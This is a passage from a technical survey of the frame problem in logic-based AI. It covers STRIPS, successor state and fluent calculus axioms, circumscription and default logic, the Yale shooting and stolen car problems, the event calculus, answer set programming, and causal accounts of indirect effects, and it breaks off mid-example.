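Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved that every well-formed action in the basic part of PDDL satisfies the conditions. However, their proof uses the function from states to states that PDDL defines from the lists. It therefore shows that the language is consistent, but the designer still has to make sure that the lists fit a real store with a spring on its door.

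Nilsson and Fikes had already met the problem of indirect changes. If one box is at position a and another is right beside that position, the program may infer that the boxes are next to each other and store this as a new fact. When the robot pushes the first box away, the inferred fact must be deleted too, but the delete list for pushing cannot easily include every fact the program might have inferred from the box's position. They therefore chose primitive predicates, such as an object's position, and required the delete lists to cover only those. STRIPS stores every inferred fact together with the primitive facts it depends on, and checks that those primitive facts are all still present before using the inferred one.

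STRIPS deliberately removes any formula that contains a fact on the delete list, even inside a longer statement, so it sometimes deletes something true. In the original program this only loses information, because a missing formula is treated as unproved. If missing facts count as false, the same deletion can introduce an error. The check on inferred facts works only where the program knows which primitive facts each one depends on. Finding indirect effects from general laws requires other methods, which a later section describes.

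### The work of carrying facts forward

Successor state axioms shorten the description of a domain but don't solve the inferential frame problem, because a reasoner must still carry unchanged facts from one situation to the next. Thielscher wrote in *Towards State Update Axioms* (1998) that, in this respect, "nothing seems gained" by replacing the explicit frame axioms.

In a domain with 200 fluents, a plan might have ten actions that each change three fluents. To know the whole state after every action, a program that uses successor state axioms applies all 200 axioms ten times, or 2,000 applications. Thirty of these produce a change, and the other 1,970 only establish that a fluent kept its value. A program with add and delete lists makes only the 30 changes to its stored state.

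That comparison assumes that the program doesn't copy the whole state at each step. A planner that compares many possible plans has to keep many states, and if it copies all 200 values for each one, it is again handling the unchanged facts one by one. Nilsson and Fikes planned bookkeeping techniques to avoid such copying.

It also assumes the program needs the whole state. If the program only has to check the plan, regression can take little computation. Suppose the plan has ten actions, each with one precondition, and the goal is a single fluent. The first precondition needs no regression, the second needs one step, and so on up to nine steps for the tenth, which makes 45. The goal needs ten more, so 55 steps are enough if the formulas do not grow during regression. Storing the state is better when the program must answer many queries about each state, such as which of fifty actions are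 possible next.

### Updating the whole state in one equation

STRIPS avoids the work by computing new states outside logic, and planners that treat missing facts as false also need to know the whole initial state. Thielscher wanted to avoid the work within classical logic and with incomplete knowledge. He started from an earlier proposal to write one successor state axiom per action. If another formula lists exactly which fluents are true at the start, substituting it into the axiom gives the complete list for the next situation in one step. This fails when a fluent's value is unknown, because listing exactly the true fluents implies that all the others are false.

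His solution was a new version of the fluent calculus, a formalism about ten years old by then. It treats the whole state as a single object. State(s) stands for the collection of all fluents that are true in situation s, and the symbol ∘ joins fluents into a collection in which order does not matter. A variable can stand for the unknown part. If the door is open, the parcel is outside and unpainted, and nobody knows whether the lamp is on, the initial state is:

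```
State(S0) = doorOpen ∘ z      where z contains neither inStore nor red
```

The variable z contains lampOn if the lamp is on, and does not contain it otherwise. Each action then has a state update axiom, which in the simplest case is an equation between two states:

```
State(result(a, s)) ∘ (fluents made false) = State(s) ∘ (fluents made true)
```

For carrying a parcel in from outside, the equation adds inStore to the old state. For painting an unpainted parcel, it adds red. Let S1 be the situation after carrying and S2 the situation after carrying and painting:

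```
State(S1) = doorOpen ∘ z ∘ inStore
State(S2) = doorOpen ∘ z ∘ inStore ∘ red
```

Each line takes one substitution, which also carries along the open door and whatever is in z. If the robot then returns the parcel, leading to S3, the equation is:

```
State(S3) ∘ inStore = State(S2)
```

Adding inStore to the new state must give the old state, so the new state must be doorOpen ∘ z ∘ red. Removing inStore this way works only if listing a fluent twice differs from listing it once. Otherwise, adding inStore to a state that already contained it could also give the old state, and the parcel might still be in the store. The symbol ∘ therefore does not follow the rule of ordinary logic that "p and p" is equivalent to "p", and a separate axiom states that no state contains the same fluent twice.

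His main example is a murder mystery. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks some and dies of poison. A witness establishes that the tea was not poisoned beforehand, but nobody knows whether the milk was. If it was, the update for pouring adds the fact that the tea is poisoned, and the update for drinking removes the fact that the aunt is alive. If it was not, she is still alive after both actions. She is dead, so the milk was poisoned. This conclusion depends on an initial state that leaves open whether the milk was poisoned, and a complete list of true facts cannot represent such a state. Concluding that the nephew, who drank nothing, is still alive requires no separate step.

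One drawback is the number of equations. Painting a parcel red needs two. One adds red to the state, and the other leaves the state unchanged if the parcel is already red, because adding red again would list it twice. An action with n conditional effects can need 2^n equations, one for each combination of effects, or 1,024 for ten effects. Thielscher thought this acceptable because most actions have few effects compared with the number of fluents. Theorem provers can also have trouble with collections whose order does not matter, although he noted that efficient algorithms exist for this kind of equation.

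He excluded actions that may have infinitely many effects, such as exploding a bomb that destroys everything near it. The axiom for the explosion can define the set of destroyed objects but not list them, so the program still has to work out what the new state contains. For all other actions with definite results, he proved that the equations agree with the successor state axioms derived from the same effect axioms.

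For the ten-action plan, the methods compare as follows if the program computes the whole state after each action:

| Method | Changes | Unchanged facts handled one at a time | Allows unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame axioms | 30 | 1,970 | yes |
| Successor state axioms | 30 | 1,970 | yes |
| Add and delete lists, missing facts false | 30 | 0 | no |
| Fluent calculus | 30, in 10 updates | 0 | yes |

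### The sleeping dog strategy

In 1987 the AI researcher Drew McDermott named the general approach the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. A program updates the parts of its description that represent what has changed and does not examine the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most AI programs that reason with explicit symbols use some variant of this strategy.

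The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard while a spoon is resting in the cup. Suppose that the robot puts the cup on a table, and that the action's lists mention only the cup's location:

```
before    at(cup, cupboard)    in(spoon, cup)    at(spoon, cupboard)
after     at(cup, table)       in(spoon, cup)    at(spoon, cupboard)
```

The new description puts the spoon both in the cup and in the cupboard, although the cup is now on the table. A theorem prover could derive a contradiction if it also had an axiom that whatever is in a cup is where the cup is. The program updates the description without attempting such a proof, so it keeps the wrong location for the spoon.

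A designer who has thought of the spoon can add a conditional effect that updates the location of everything in the cup when the cup moves. Alternatively, the program can store only that the spoon is in the cup and infer the spoon's location when needed, much as STRIPS separates primitive facts from inferred ones. Neither repair covers a saucer that sticks to the cup's wet base, so that case needs a separate rule.

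The wrong location does no harm unless the robot needs the spoon. If its next task is to stir the tea, it will go back to the cupboard for a spoon that is already on the table. The robot could instead re-examine every stored fact after every action, but in the ten-action plan that would again require the 2,000 checks. Even then, it would find the mistake only if it had a rule connecting the spoon's location to the cup's.

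## Persistence as a default assumption

The sleeping dog strategy builds the law of inertia into a program's update procedure, where the program cannot reason about it. In the 1980s, several researchers tried to state the law in logic as a default, a rule that applies unless something blocks it. Unlike successor state axioms, a default does not require a complete list of the causes of each change, and new information can override it.

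### Minimizing abnormality

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, wrote the law of inertia with a predicate ab, short for "abnormal". His axioms concerned blocks that a robot can move and paint. A block keeps its location through an event unless something is abnormal about that block's location and that event, and a similar axiom covers its colour. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, stated the proposal for all fluents at once. This requires a notation that treats fluents as objects, so that red(s) becomes holds(red, s):

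```
holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))
```

If a fluent f is true in situation s, it is still true after action a, unless f is abnormal with respect to a in s. Each abnormality concerns one fluent, one action and one situation, so a parcel that loses its paint on the way into the store does not become abnormal in its location as a result. McCarthy wanted this separation because every object is abnormal in some way.

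A program must establish that ab is false before it can use the axiom to conclude that a fact persists. Stating "not abnormal" for every pair of an action and a fact it leaves unchanged would take as much writing as the frame axioms. McCarthy instead used circumscription, which makes ab true of as few things as the other axioms allow.

Circumscription compares models. A model is an interpretation of the symbols that makes all the axioms true. Here, each model describes a possible history of the robot's world and the abnormalities in it. One model is smaller than another if its set of abnormalities is a proper subset of the other's, and a model is minimal if no model is smaller. The program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal model.

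Suppose the parcel is red in S0 and the robot carries it. In one model it stays red and nothing is abnormal. In another the paint comes off, so ab(red, carry, S0) is true. The empty set is a proper subset of the set with one abnormality, so only the first history survives and the program concludes that the parcel is still red. With A(ab, holds) for all the axioms together, circumscription adds this condition:

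```
there are no ab′ and holds′ such that A(ab′, holds′) is true
and ab′ is true of strictly fewer things than ab
```

Suppose the designer adds the tub of white paint that contradicted the ordinary frame axiom for colour. With the abnormality axiom, ab(red, carry, S0) holds in every model, so the program no longer derives that the parcel stays red, and there is no contradiction.

If the program has no information about whether there is a tub, the result depends on what circumscription may vary. Circumscription compares two models only if they agree on everything the designer has chosen to hold fixed. If the tub is fixed, histories with a tub are compared only with one another, so some minimal models contain a ruined parcel and the program can't determine the parcel's colour. If the tub may vary, a history without a tub is preferred to every history with one, and the program concludes that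 there is no tub and the parcel stays red.

Letting too many predicates vary in circumscription can also cause problems. In McCarthy's axioms about flying, things normally don't fly and birds are an exception, so every bird counts as an abnormality. He pointed out that if circumscription can also vary which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, it implies that there are no birds.

McCarthy thought that a default can be a convention of communication and need not be a claim about frequencies. If a customer orders a cage for a bird and the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the bird can't fly, the customer should say so. The same convention can justify the inference that the door stayed open while the robot painted.

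### Reiter's frame default

Reiter had proposed another way to write the law in 1980, as part of his default logic. A default in this logic is a rule of inference with a premise, a justification and a conclusion. His rule for persistence, which he called the frame default, is in the present notation:

```
holds(f, s) : M holds(f, result(a, s))
--------------------------------------
        holds(f, result(a, s))
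```

The rule uses no abnormality predicate. The letter M means "it is consistent to assume", so if f is true in s and the program can consistently assume that f is true after the action, it may conclude that it is.

The rule looks circular, because a default can be applied only if its justification is consistent with the program's conclusions, and those conclusions depend on which defaults it has applied. Reiter's solution starts with a guessed set of sentences, E, and derives everything that follows from the axioms by classical logic and by the defaults whose justifications are consistent with E. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension, meaning an acceptable set of conclusions.

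If we guess that the red parcel is still red after the robot carries it, the default's justification is consistent with the guess. The default therefore applies, and we can derive that the parcel is still red, which matches the guess. If we instead guess that the parcel is no longer red, the guess blocks the default, but nothing lets us derive that the parcel is no longer red, so the guess fails.

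Some theories have more than one extension. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either default blocks the other, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. Hanks and McDermott counted a sentence as a consequence only if it is in every extension, so nothing follows about Nixon's pacifism. That is sensible here because the rules give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

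### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested whether such logics draw the right conclusions about a very simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a man, whom later writers call Fred. Fred should die. Their four axioms are, with "not alive" for "dead":

```
1. holds(alive, S0)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬holds(alive, result(shoot, s))
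4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))
```

Fred is alive at the start. Loading the gun makes it loaded. Shooting with a loaded gun kills him, which makes alive abnormal with respect to that shot. Axiom 4 is the law of inertia. No axiom gives waiting an effect, so whatever was true before the wait should still be true after it.

Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 after waiting and S3 after shooting. Two histories matter:

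| | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | alive | alive |
| S1, after load | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after wait | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after shoot | not alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Abnormalities | ab(alive, shoot, S2) | ab(loaded, wait, S1) |

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded without explanation during the wait. This is consistent with the axioms because Axiom 4 allows a fluent to lapse if it is abnormal, and the model makes loaded abnormal with respect to the wait. Axiom 3 then does not apply to the shot because the gun is empty, so alive is not abnormal and Fred survives.

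Each model has exactly one abnormality, different from the other's. No model can have none, because if nothing were abnormal, Fred would stay alive and the gun would stay loaded until S2, and axiom 3 would then make the shot abnormal. Both models are therefore minimal, and Hanks and McDermott found no others. The program can conclude that Fred is alive in S2, but only that he is alive or dead in S3.

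A history in which Fred dies during the wait is not minimal under these axioms. The gun would still be loaded at the shot, so axiom 3 would still require ab(alive, shoot, S2), and the death during the wait would add another abnormality. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) did not explicitly state that shooting causes an abnormality. In their version, shooting a man who is already dead changes nothing, so the history in which Fred dies during the wait is a third minimal model.

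Counting abnormalities doesn't help, since each model has one, and in some versions of the story it makes matters worse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the gun starts unloaded, and firing it unloads it again. The entry counts one violation of inertia in each outcome, but by its own axioms the intended outcome has three changes (the loading, the death and the unloading by the shot) and the unwanted outcome has only two. Minimizing the number of changes would therefore lead to the conclusion that Fred lives.

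The number of changes also depends on the choice of fluents. *Causality, Modality and Explanation* (2008) raises the question of what an "amount of change" is, given that the usual method fixes a language and collects the changes in its primitive terms. Replacing alive with two fluents, one for breathing and one for a heartbeat, would make Fred's death count as two changes instead of one, even though the story is the same.

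The problem can arise whenever an action relies on a condition that has to persist through an earlier action. For example, the parcel robot's plan to paint the parcel and then carry it in relies on the door staying open during the painting. If the law of inertia applies to false fluents as well as true ones, the parcel in the intended history changes colour during the painting and location during the carrying. In an unwanted history, the door slams during the painting and the parcel stays outside. Both histories include the change of colour, but only the intended one includes a change in inStore and only the unwanted one includes a change in doorOpen, so again neither set of changes contains the other.

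### The case against nonmonotonic logic

Hanks and McDermott argued that the failure was not peculiar to circumscription. They kept the four axioms and replaced circumscription with a default in Reiter's logic:

```
: M ¬ab(f, a, s)
----------------
  ¬ab(f, a, s)
```

The default rule lets the program assume that anything is normal if the assumption is consistent. The resulting theory has two extensions, which match the two minimal models. Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, and again after replacing the situation calculus with a different representation of time. They called the problem "independent of the logic used" and the logics they considered "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning.

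Their diagnosis explains why the result surprised people. The conflict in the shooting is between instances of a single rule, rather than between two rules as in the Nixon example. A reasoner who starts at S0 and works forwards assumes that the gun stays loaded, and then has to accept that the shot is abnormal. A reasoner who starts at S3 and works backwards assumes that the shot is normal, so the gun must have been empty and the wait abnormal. Both assume normality wherever they can, and the logics provide no basis for preferring the forward reasoner.

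In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), a reply to an earlier and longer report by Hanks and McDermott, McCarthy agreed that they had raised important problems but was surprised by "the generality of your pessimistic conclusions" on so little evidence. He thought that all three logics might handle the story with revised axioms, for example by treating causes as objects. He wrote that a definite negative result would have to identify a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. An earlier result based on monotonicity had done this, but the failure of one set of axioms was not enough to do so.

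He also denied that a good theory must have a unique minimal model. In his view, circumscription should answer the questions it can and leave the others open. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, it leaves open whether Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. If Republicans are also normally conservative, it still concludes that Nixon was conservative. Having several minimal models is a problem in the shooting example because people see no real uncertainty there.

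### Preferring later changes

One response was to make the logic itself work forward in time, selecting the possible histories in which changes happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham called this chronological minimality. His own logic minimizes what a reasoner knows about each situation, from earlier to later, and gives a single minimal model for a restricted class of theories. Lifschitz proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimizes a predicate one point at a time in an order the designer specifies, so that minimizing earlier abnormalities can take priority.

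Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, defined the preference directly on models. In his version, time is a series of numbered instants, and a model records when each fact stops being true. Model A is at least as good as model B if, for every change in A, B has either the same change or an earlier change that A lacks.

In Kautz's version of the shooting, the gun is loaded at time 1, someone fires it at time 3, and the victim should be dead at time 4. In the intended model, alive and loaded both end at time 4. If loaded ends at time 3 in the unwanted model, that change comes before either change in the intended model and is absent from it, so the intended model is at least as good. The reverse does not hold, because the intended model has no change at or before time 3 to offset the early unloading. The intended model is therefore strictly better, and Kautz proved from a modified circumscription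 formula that the victim dies.

The preference also fails when the axioms state that a fact will end eventually but set no limit on when. Every model is then worse than one in which the fact ends later, so no model is best and the formula becomes inconsistent. Kautz noted that giving the unknown time a name avoids this problem, because his comparison holds the meaning of names fixed.

Hanks and McDermott accepted that chronological minimality gives the right answer in the gun example. They doubted that expressing it as circumscription added anything, because the answer comes from the preference for late changes, which people have to justify separately. They also did not think this preference was right in general, because if several years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

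Kautz himself gave a more damaging counterexample, now known as the stolen car problem. A man leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and goes to his office. At time 1000 he looks out of the window and sees that the car is gone. The preference for late changes implies that the car was in the lot until the last possible moment before then. But he has no reason to think so, since someone could have stolen it five minutes after he parked.

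Ordinary circumscription does better here. If he parked at time 0, there is one possible history for each time at which the car might have disappeared. Each history contains a single, different abnormality, so circumscription prefers none of them and implies only that the car disappeared at some point, which is correct. In the shooting story, the same lack of preference gave the wrong result because it left open that the gun had unloaded itself, which people would not accept. Nothing in that story could have emptied the gun, whereas something must have removed the car. Kautz concluded that persistence needs "a richer theory of causation", and that preferring later changes often works only because causes come before their effects.

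### Minimizing causes and events

In 1989, Andrew Baker found a repair that still minimizes abnormality without any preference about time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added axioms guaranteeing that a situation exists for every combination of fluents, held fixed which fluents are true in which situations, and let circumscription vary the situation each action leads to.

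Every model then contains a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, whether or not that situation occurs in the story. Shooting in that situation is abnormal for alive in every model, so if waiting unloads the gun, it adds an abnormality without removing that one. The unwanted model therefore has strictly more abnormalities than the intended one and is not minimal.

Other researchers stopped minimizing changes and minimized their causes. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a clear example. It represents what happened as a list of events at numbered times, and separate statements describe which fluents each event starts or ends. ArtInt's *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, part of an online textbook, gives two rules that cover persistence for every fluent:

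```
holds(f, t) ← happens(e, t0), t0 < t, initiates(e, f, t0),
              not clipped(t0, f, t)
clipped(t0, f, t) ← happens(e, t1), t0 < t1, t1 < t,
                    terminates(e, f, t1)
```

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". A fluent is true at time t if an earlier event made it true and no event in between made it false. The word "not" stands for negation as failure, which means that a program treats a statement as false if it tries and fails to prove it.

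The shooting needs these statements:

```
happens(start, 0)      initiates(start, alive, t)
happens(load, 1)       initiates(load, loaded, t)
happens(wait, 2)
happens(shoot, 3)      terminates(shoot, alive, t) ← holds(loaded, t)
```

To find out whether Fred is alive at time 4, the program looks for an event that made him alive and finds the start, at time 0. It then looks for an event between 0 and 4 that ended his life. The shot at time 3 killed him if the gun was loaded. Loading at time 1 made it loaded, and the only event between 1 and 3 is the wait, which terminates nothing, so the gun was still loaded at time 3. The shot therefore killed Fred, and the program cannot prove that he is alive at time 4.

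In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan used circumscription instead of negation as failure. It minimizes `happens`, `initiates` and `terminates`, so the only events and effects are those the description requires. According to the reference article *Event calculus*, circumscription of the statements about effects must leave out the general persistence axioms. This rules out the outcome in which Fred survives the shot. If the program minimized `terminates` with all the axioms in force, it could avoid having the shot kill Fred by having the wait unload the gun. There would again be two sets of terminations, neither containing the other. Without the persistence axioms, the wait unloading the gun is an extra termination that nothing requires.

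For a description like this one, circumscribing the predicate *terminates* turns the description's "if" into "if and only if", so an event ends a fluent exactly when the event is a shot, the fluent is *alive* and the gun is loaded. Shanahan describes his solution as reducing to this kind of completion, which is monotonic. The completion resembles the completeness assumption behind successor state axioms, but the designer obtains it by minimizing the predicates, and can minimize again after adding an event or an effect.

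In the stolen car example, if the event list contains only the parking, the completed description implies that the car is still in the lot, which contradicts the observation. Suppose the designer adds theft as a possible event, includes the observation, and asks for the smallest sets of events that account for it. Each set adds one theft at some time before the man finds out, and no time is better than another. The same comparison gives the right result for the gun, even if the designer includes unloading as a possible event, because a history with an unloading adds an event to the story that no observation requires.

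In *Motivated Action Theory*, Stein and Morgenstern (1989) developed a similar idea into a logic in which actions happen only if something motivates them, either an explicit statement that the action occurred or a chain of causes leading to it. They designed the theory to predict what follows from a story and to explain what went wrong when the outcome is unexpected, and they showed that it solves the Yale shooting problem.

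A program that minimizes events can leave open when an event happened, but its designer must still describe every kind of event it should consider. If the designer describes only theft, the program will conclude that someone stole a missing car, though a tow truck may have taken it.

### The persistence rule in answer set programming

Reiter's frame default eventually gave the right result as well, in a form that computers can run efficiently. Answer set programming describes a problem with rules and uses a program called a solver to find the sets of facts that the rules support. The law of inertia takes one line:

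```
holds(f, t+1) ← holds(f, t), not ¬holds(f, t+1)
```

If f is true at one time and nothing shows that it is false at the next, it stays true. In the rule, ¬ means that a fact is false, while "not" means that the program cannot derive the expression after it. A second rule of the same form keeps false fluents false.

This is the frame default in another notation. The premise stays the same, and the justification "it is consistent to assume that f is true" becomes "there is no proof that f is false". Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, remarked that writing the default this way makes its similarity to the event calculus clearer.

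Changing to the frame default does not fix the shooting example if the effect of the shot remains an ordinary implication. Suppose a reasoner applies the default to alive three times and concludes that Fred is alive in S3. Under the implication, Fred is dead in S3 if the gun was loaded in S2, so the reasoner can infer by contraposition that the gun was not loaded in S2. That conclusion blocks the default for loaded and produces the unwanted extension again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy obtains the same extension with a default that applies to both true and false fluents.

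In an answer set program, the designer writes the effect as a rule too:

```
¬holds(alive, t+1) ← occurs(shoot, t), holds(loaded, t)
```

The program can use this rule only from right to left. Fred's survival is no reason to conclude that the gun was empty. Let the loading occur at time 0, the waiting at time 1 and the shooting at time 2. The solver derives:

```
holds(loaded, 1)      from the loading
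holds(loaded, 2)      persistence, since nothing shows it is false
¬holds(alive, 3)      from the shot
```

Fred stays alive up to time 2 by persistence, but the last line blocks the rule from carrying this on to time 3. To reach the unwanted outcome, the solver would have to derive that the gun is not loaded at time 2. Only the rule that carries false fluents forward could produce this, and it would need the gun to be unloaded at time 1, just after it was loaded. The program therefore has one answer set, in which Fred dies. *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance* encodes the story in a related language and also obtains a single answer set, in which the gun stays loaded until the shot and the victim is dead afterwards.

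The direction of the rules matters more than the choice of default. If the designer keeps the predicate ab but writes all of Hanks and McDermott's axioms as one-way rules, the program again has one answer set. No rule makes loaded abnormal during the wait, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills Fred.

In the stolen car example, if the designer simply adds the fact that the car is not in the lot at time 1000, the persistence rule keeps it there until time 999, the same unreasonable conclusion that chronological minimization produces. The designer can avoid this by letting the program choose whether a theft occurs at each time, and using the observation only to reject answer sets in which the car is still there at time 1000. If at most one theft can occur, at any time from 0 to 999, there are 1,000 answer sets that differ only in when it happened. In planning, the program similarly chooses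 the actions and rejects answer sets that do not reach the goal.

In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz argued that the pessimism of 1987 rested on a test of the wrong rule. Hanks and McDermott had translated McCarthy's abnormality theory into default logic, with the default that things are not abnormal. They never used Reiter's frame default, so in Lifschitz's view they had not shown that it could not work. Nobody else had tried it on a specific domain either. Reiter had only proposed it, and researchers had no default logic software to check its consequences.

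The criticism was partly right. McCarthy had hoped that his axioms would give the correct results for moving and painting blocks, but Lifschitz confirms that they have unintended minimal models. The mistake was to infer that the logics themselves could not express persistence. The answer set program shows that Reiter's logic can express it without any explicit preference for earlier or later changes, provided that the designer writes effects as rules.

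In 1987 researchers discovered that rules with negation as failure in the programming language Prolog behave like Reiter's defaults. Prolog systems already existed when Reiter published his logic in 1980, so a partial implementation had been available, but no one had noticed. A precise definition of answer sets followed in 1990, and by the late 1990s solvers could compute them with techniques from satisfiability solving. Lifschitz gave a modern solver the example in which Bob enters a room where Alice already is, and its output was that both are in the room.

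By 2001 the persistence rule was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for the system of jets that manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in orbit. The program checked whether the crew could still carry out a manoeuvre after several components had failed. One of its rules states that a wire keeps its signal from one time to the next unless the program can show otherwise. According to Lifschitz, the designers preferred this approach to explanation closure axioms because a list of the direct causes of each change would have been hard to complete. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the other effects follow from rules about how the device works.

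## Indirect effects and causal laws

A program can carry forward only the facts that an action leaves unchanged. To identify these facts, it needs to know the action's indirect effects as well as its direct ones. The indirect effects follow from general laws about how things are connected, but the usual way of writing these laws is too weak to derive them.

### A suitcase with two latches

The standard example comes from Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*. A suitcase has two latches and a spring, and it springs open when both latches are up. Three fluents describe it: up1, up2 and open. At the start it is closed, with latch 1 down and latch 2 up, and a robot lifts latch 1. The effect axiom for lifting mentions only up1. A constraint covers the spring:

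```
up1(s) ∧ up2(s) → open(s)
```

The law of inertia cannot hold for both of the other fluents. If latch 2 stays up and the suitcase stays closed, the new situation violates the constraint, so something else has to change. An obvious policy is to change as little as possible. With latch 1 up, there are four candidates:

| Latch 2 | Suitcase | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | open | up1, open | allowed |
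| down | closed | up1, up2 | allowed |
| down | open | up1, up2, open | more change than necessary |
| up | closed | up1 | violates the constraint |

When the robot lifts latch 1, the policy allows the suitcase to open, as it should, but it also allows latch 2 to drop. Each outcome involves one change besides the lifting, and neither set of changes contains the other.

The constraint cannot settle the matter, because in classical logic it is equivalent to this formula:

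```
up1(s) ∧ ¬open(s) → ¬up2(s)
```

Both formulas exclude only one combination, a closed suitcase with both latches up. The rewritten version lets anyone who sees a closed suitcase with latch 1 up infer that latch 2 is down, but it is a poor basis for predicting what lifting a latch does. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, draws this distinction for a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are closed.

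McIlraith found the same ambiguity in a model of a power plant's water supply. If the power supply and pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a pipe called the header. When an agent turns on the pump, three outcomes are minimal: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump fails.

### Winslett's criticism of the possible worlds approach

The results of minimal change also depend on what the program compares. Ginsberg and Smith offered the possible worlds approach as a solution to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. In this approach, the program compares lists of formulas. After an action, it keeps as many of the old formulas as it can without contradicting the action's effects, and then adds the effects. It never removes protected formulas, such as physical laws.

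Winslett's *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988) showed that the answers then depend on which facts someone happened to write down. Her example is Aunt Agatha's living room, which has two ventilation ducts in the floor. Every object is either on the floor or on a duct, and each duct holds only one object. The list of formulas puts the television on duct 1, the birdcage on duct 2 and a magazine on the floor. It does not mention the newspaper, which must be on the floor because both ducts are occupied.

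A robot moves the television to the floor, which frees duct 1. The program keeps the formula that says the magazine is on the floor, so the magazine is still there. But the program had inferred the newspaper's location from both ducts being full, so it can no longer rule out that the newspaper has moved onto duct 1. Both objects were on the floor before the move, and the program treats them differently only because the magazine's location had its own formula.

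The approach can also lead to false conclusions. Agatha asks the robot to put the television on one of the ducts, and the program records that it is on duct 1 or duct 2. She then asks the robot to put it on duct 1. This is consistent with the earlier record, so the program keeps that record. Finally, she asks the robot to take the television off duct 1. Because the program still holds that the television is on duct 1 or duct 2, it infers that the television is on duct 2, though the robot may have put it on the floor.

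Winslett proposed comparing states of the world instead. For each possible current state, the program finds the states that satisfy the action's effects and the protected laws, and keeps those that differ from that starting state by a minimal set of facts. The suitcase table uses this definition. The result no longer depends on how the description is worded, but the definition still allows too many outcomes. When the television leaves duct 1, six outcomes are minimal. In three of them the birdcage moves from duct 2 to duct 1, which avoids a change by keeping duct 1 blocked. To get only the expected outcome, Winslett had to give avoiding changes of location priority over avoiding changes in which ducts are blocked or how stuffy the room is.

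Priorities would also solve the suitcase problem if the designer ranked the latches above the lid. Thielscher described a circuit in which ranking switches above other devices fails. A two-way switch feeds a lamp when it is up and a relay when it is down. Switch 2 is in the lamp's circuit, and switch 3 is in the relay's. When the relay comes on, it pulls switch 2 open. At the start, the two-way switch is down, switch 2 is closed and switch 3 is open.

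Closing switch 3 should turn on the relay, which then opens switch 2. But the ranking also allows the two-way switch to flip up by itself, leaving the relay off and lighting the lamp, because one extra switch moves in either case. The designer could rank switch 2 below the two-way switch, but would have to trace the effects through the whole circuit to know that this is necessary, and the constraints were supposed to save that work.

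### Stating what causes what

Lin's remedy was to state the direction of the connection. He added a predicate to the situation calculus, caused(f, v, s), which means that something, left unspecified, causes fluent f to have the truth value v in situation s. The suitcase needs two formulas:

```
caused(up1, true, result(lift1, s))
holds(up1, s) ∧ holds(up2, s) → caused(open, true, s)
```

Further axioms state that a fluent is true if something causes it to be true, and false if something causes it to be false. As Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, sets out, one successor state axiom then serves for every basic fluent and every possible action:

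```
holds(f, result(a, s)) ↔ caused(f, true, result(a, s))
             ∨ (holds(f, s) ∧ ¬caused(f, false, result(a, s)))
```

Circumscription keeps the set of facts that are *caused* as small as the effect axioms and causal rules allow, while holding fixed which fluents are true. Under these axioms and rules, nothing causes latch 2 to drop, so it stays up. Both latches are then up, which causes the suitcase to open under the rule about the spring.

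Contraposition still applies to that rule, but it no longer implies that latch 2 drops. The contrapositive is only that some latch is down if nothing causes the suitcase to be open. This does not provide a cause for latch 2 to drop, and under the successor state axiom it cannot drop without one.

In a written discussion of Lin's paper, Grünwald objected that it is unclear what has to happen in the real world for a fluent "to be caused" to have a value. The objection is fair, because the axioms determine how the predicate behaves in a proof but do not define causation. *A Preliminary Study on Reasoning About Causes* (2003) similarly criticizes this whole family of formalisms for using causality only as a technical tool. Lin's predicate has no argument for the cause, so a program can derive that something made the suitcase open but cannot use the predicate to report what opened it.

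McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, reached a similar result without the new predicate. They wrote causal laws as one-way rules of inference, such as this one for the spring:

```
up1 ∧ up2 ⇒ open
```

From the two latches being up, a program may derive that the suitcase is open. It may not reason in the other direction. Let S be the old state, as a set of true and negated fluents, and let E be the action's direct effects. A state S′ is a possible next state if it satisfies this equation, where L stands for any fluent or its negation and ⊢ for derivability with the help of the causal laws:

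```
S′ = { L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢ L }
```

The new state appears on both sides, so the program has to guess it and then check the guess, as with extensions in default logic. It starts from the facts that are the same in the old and new states, adds the direct effects, and derives what it can. The guess is correct if the result is exactly the guessed state. For the suitcase, the two outcomes that minimal change allowed now come apart:

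```
guess:           up1, up2, open
unchanged:       up2
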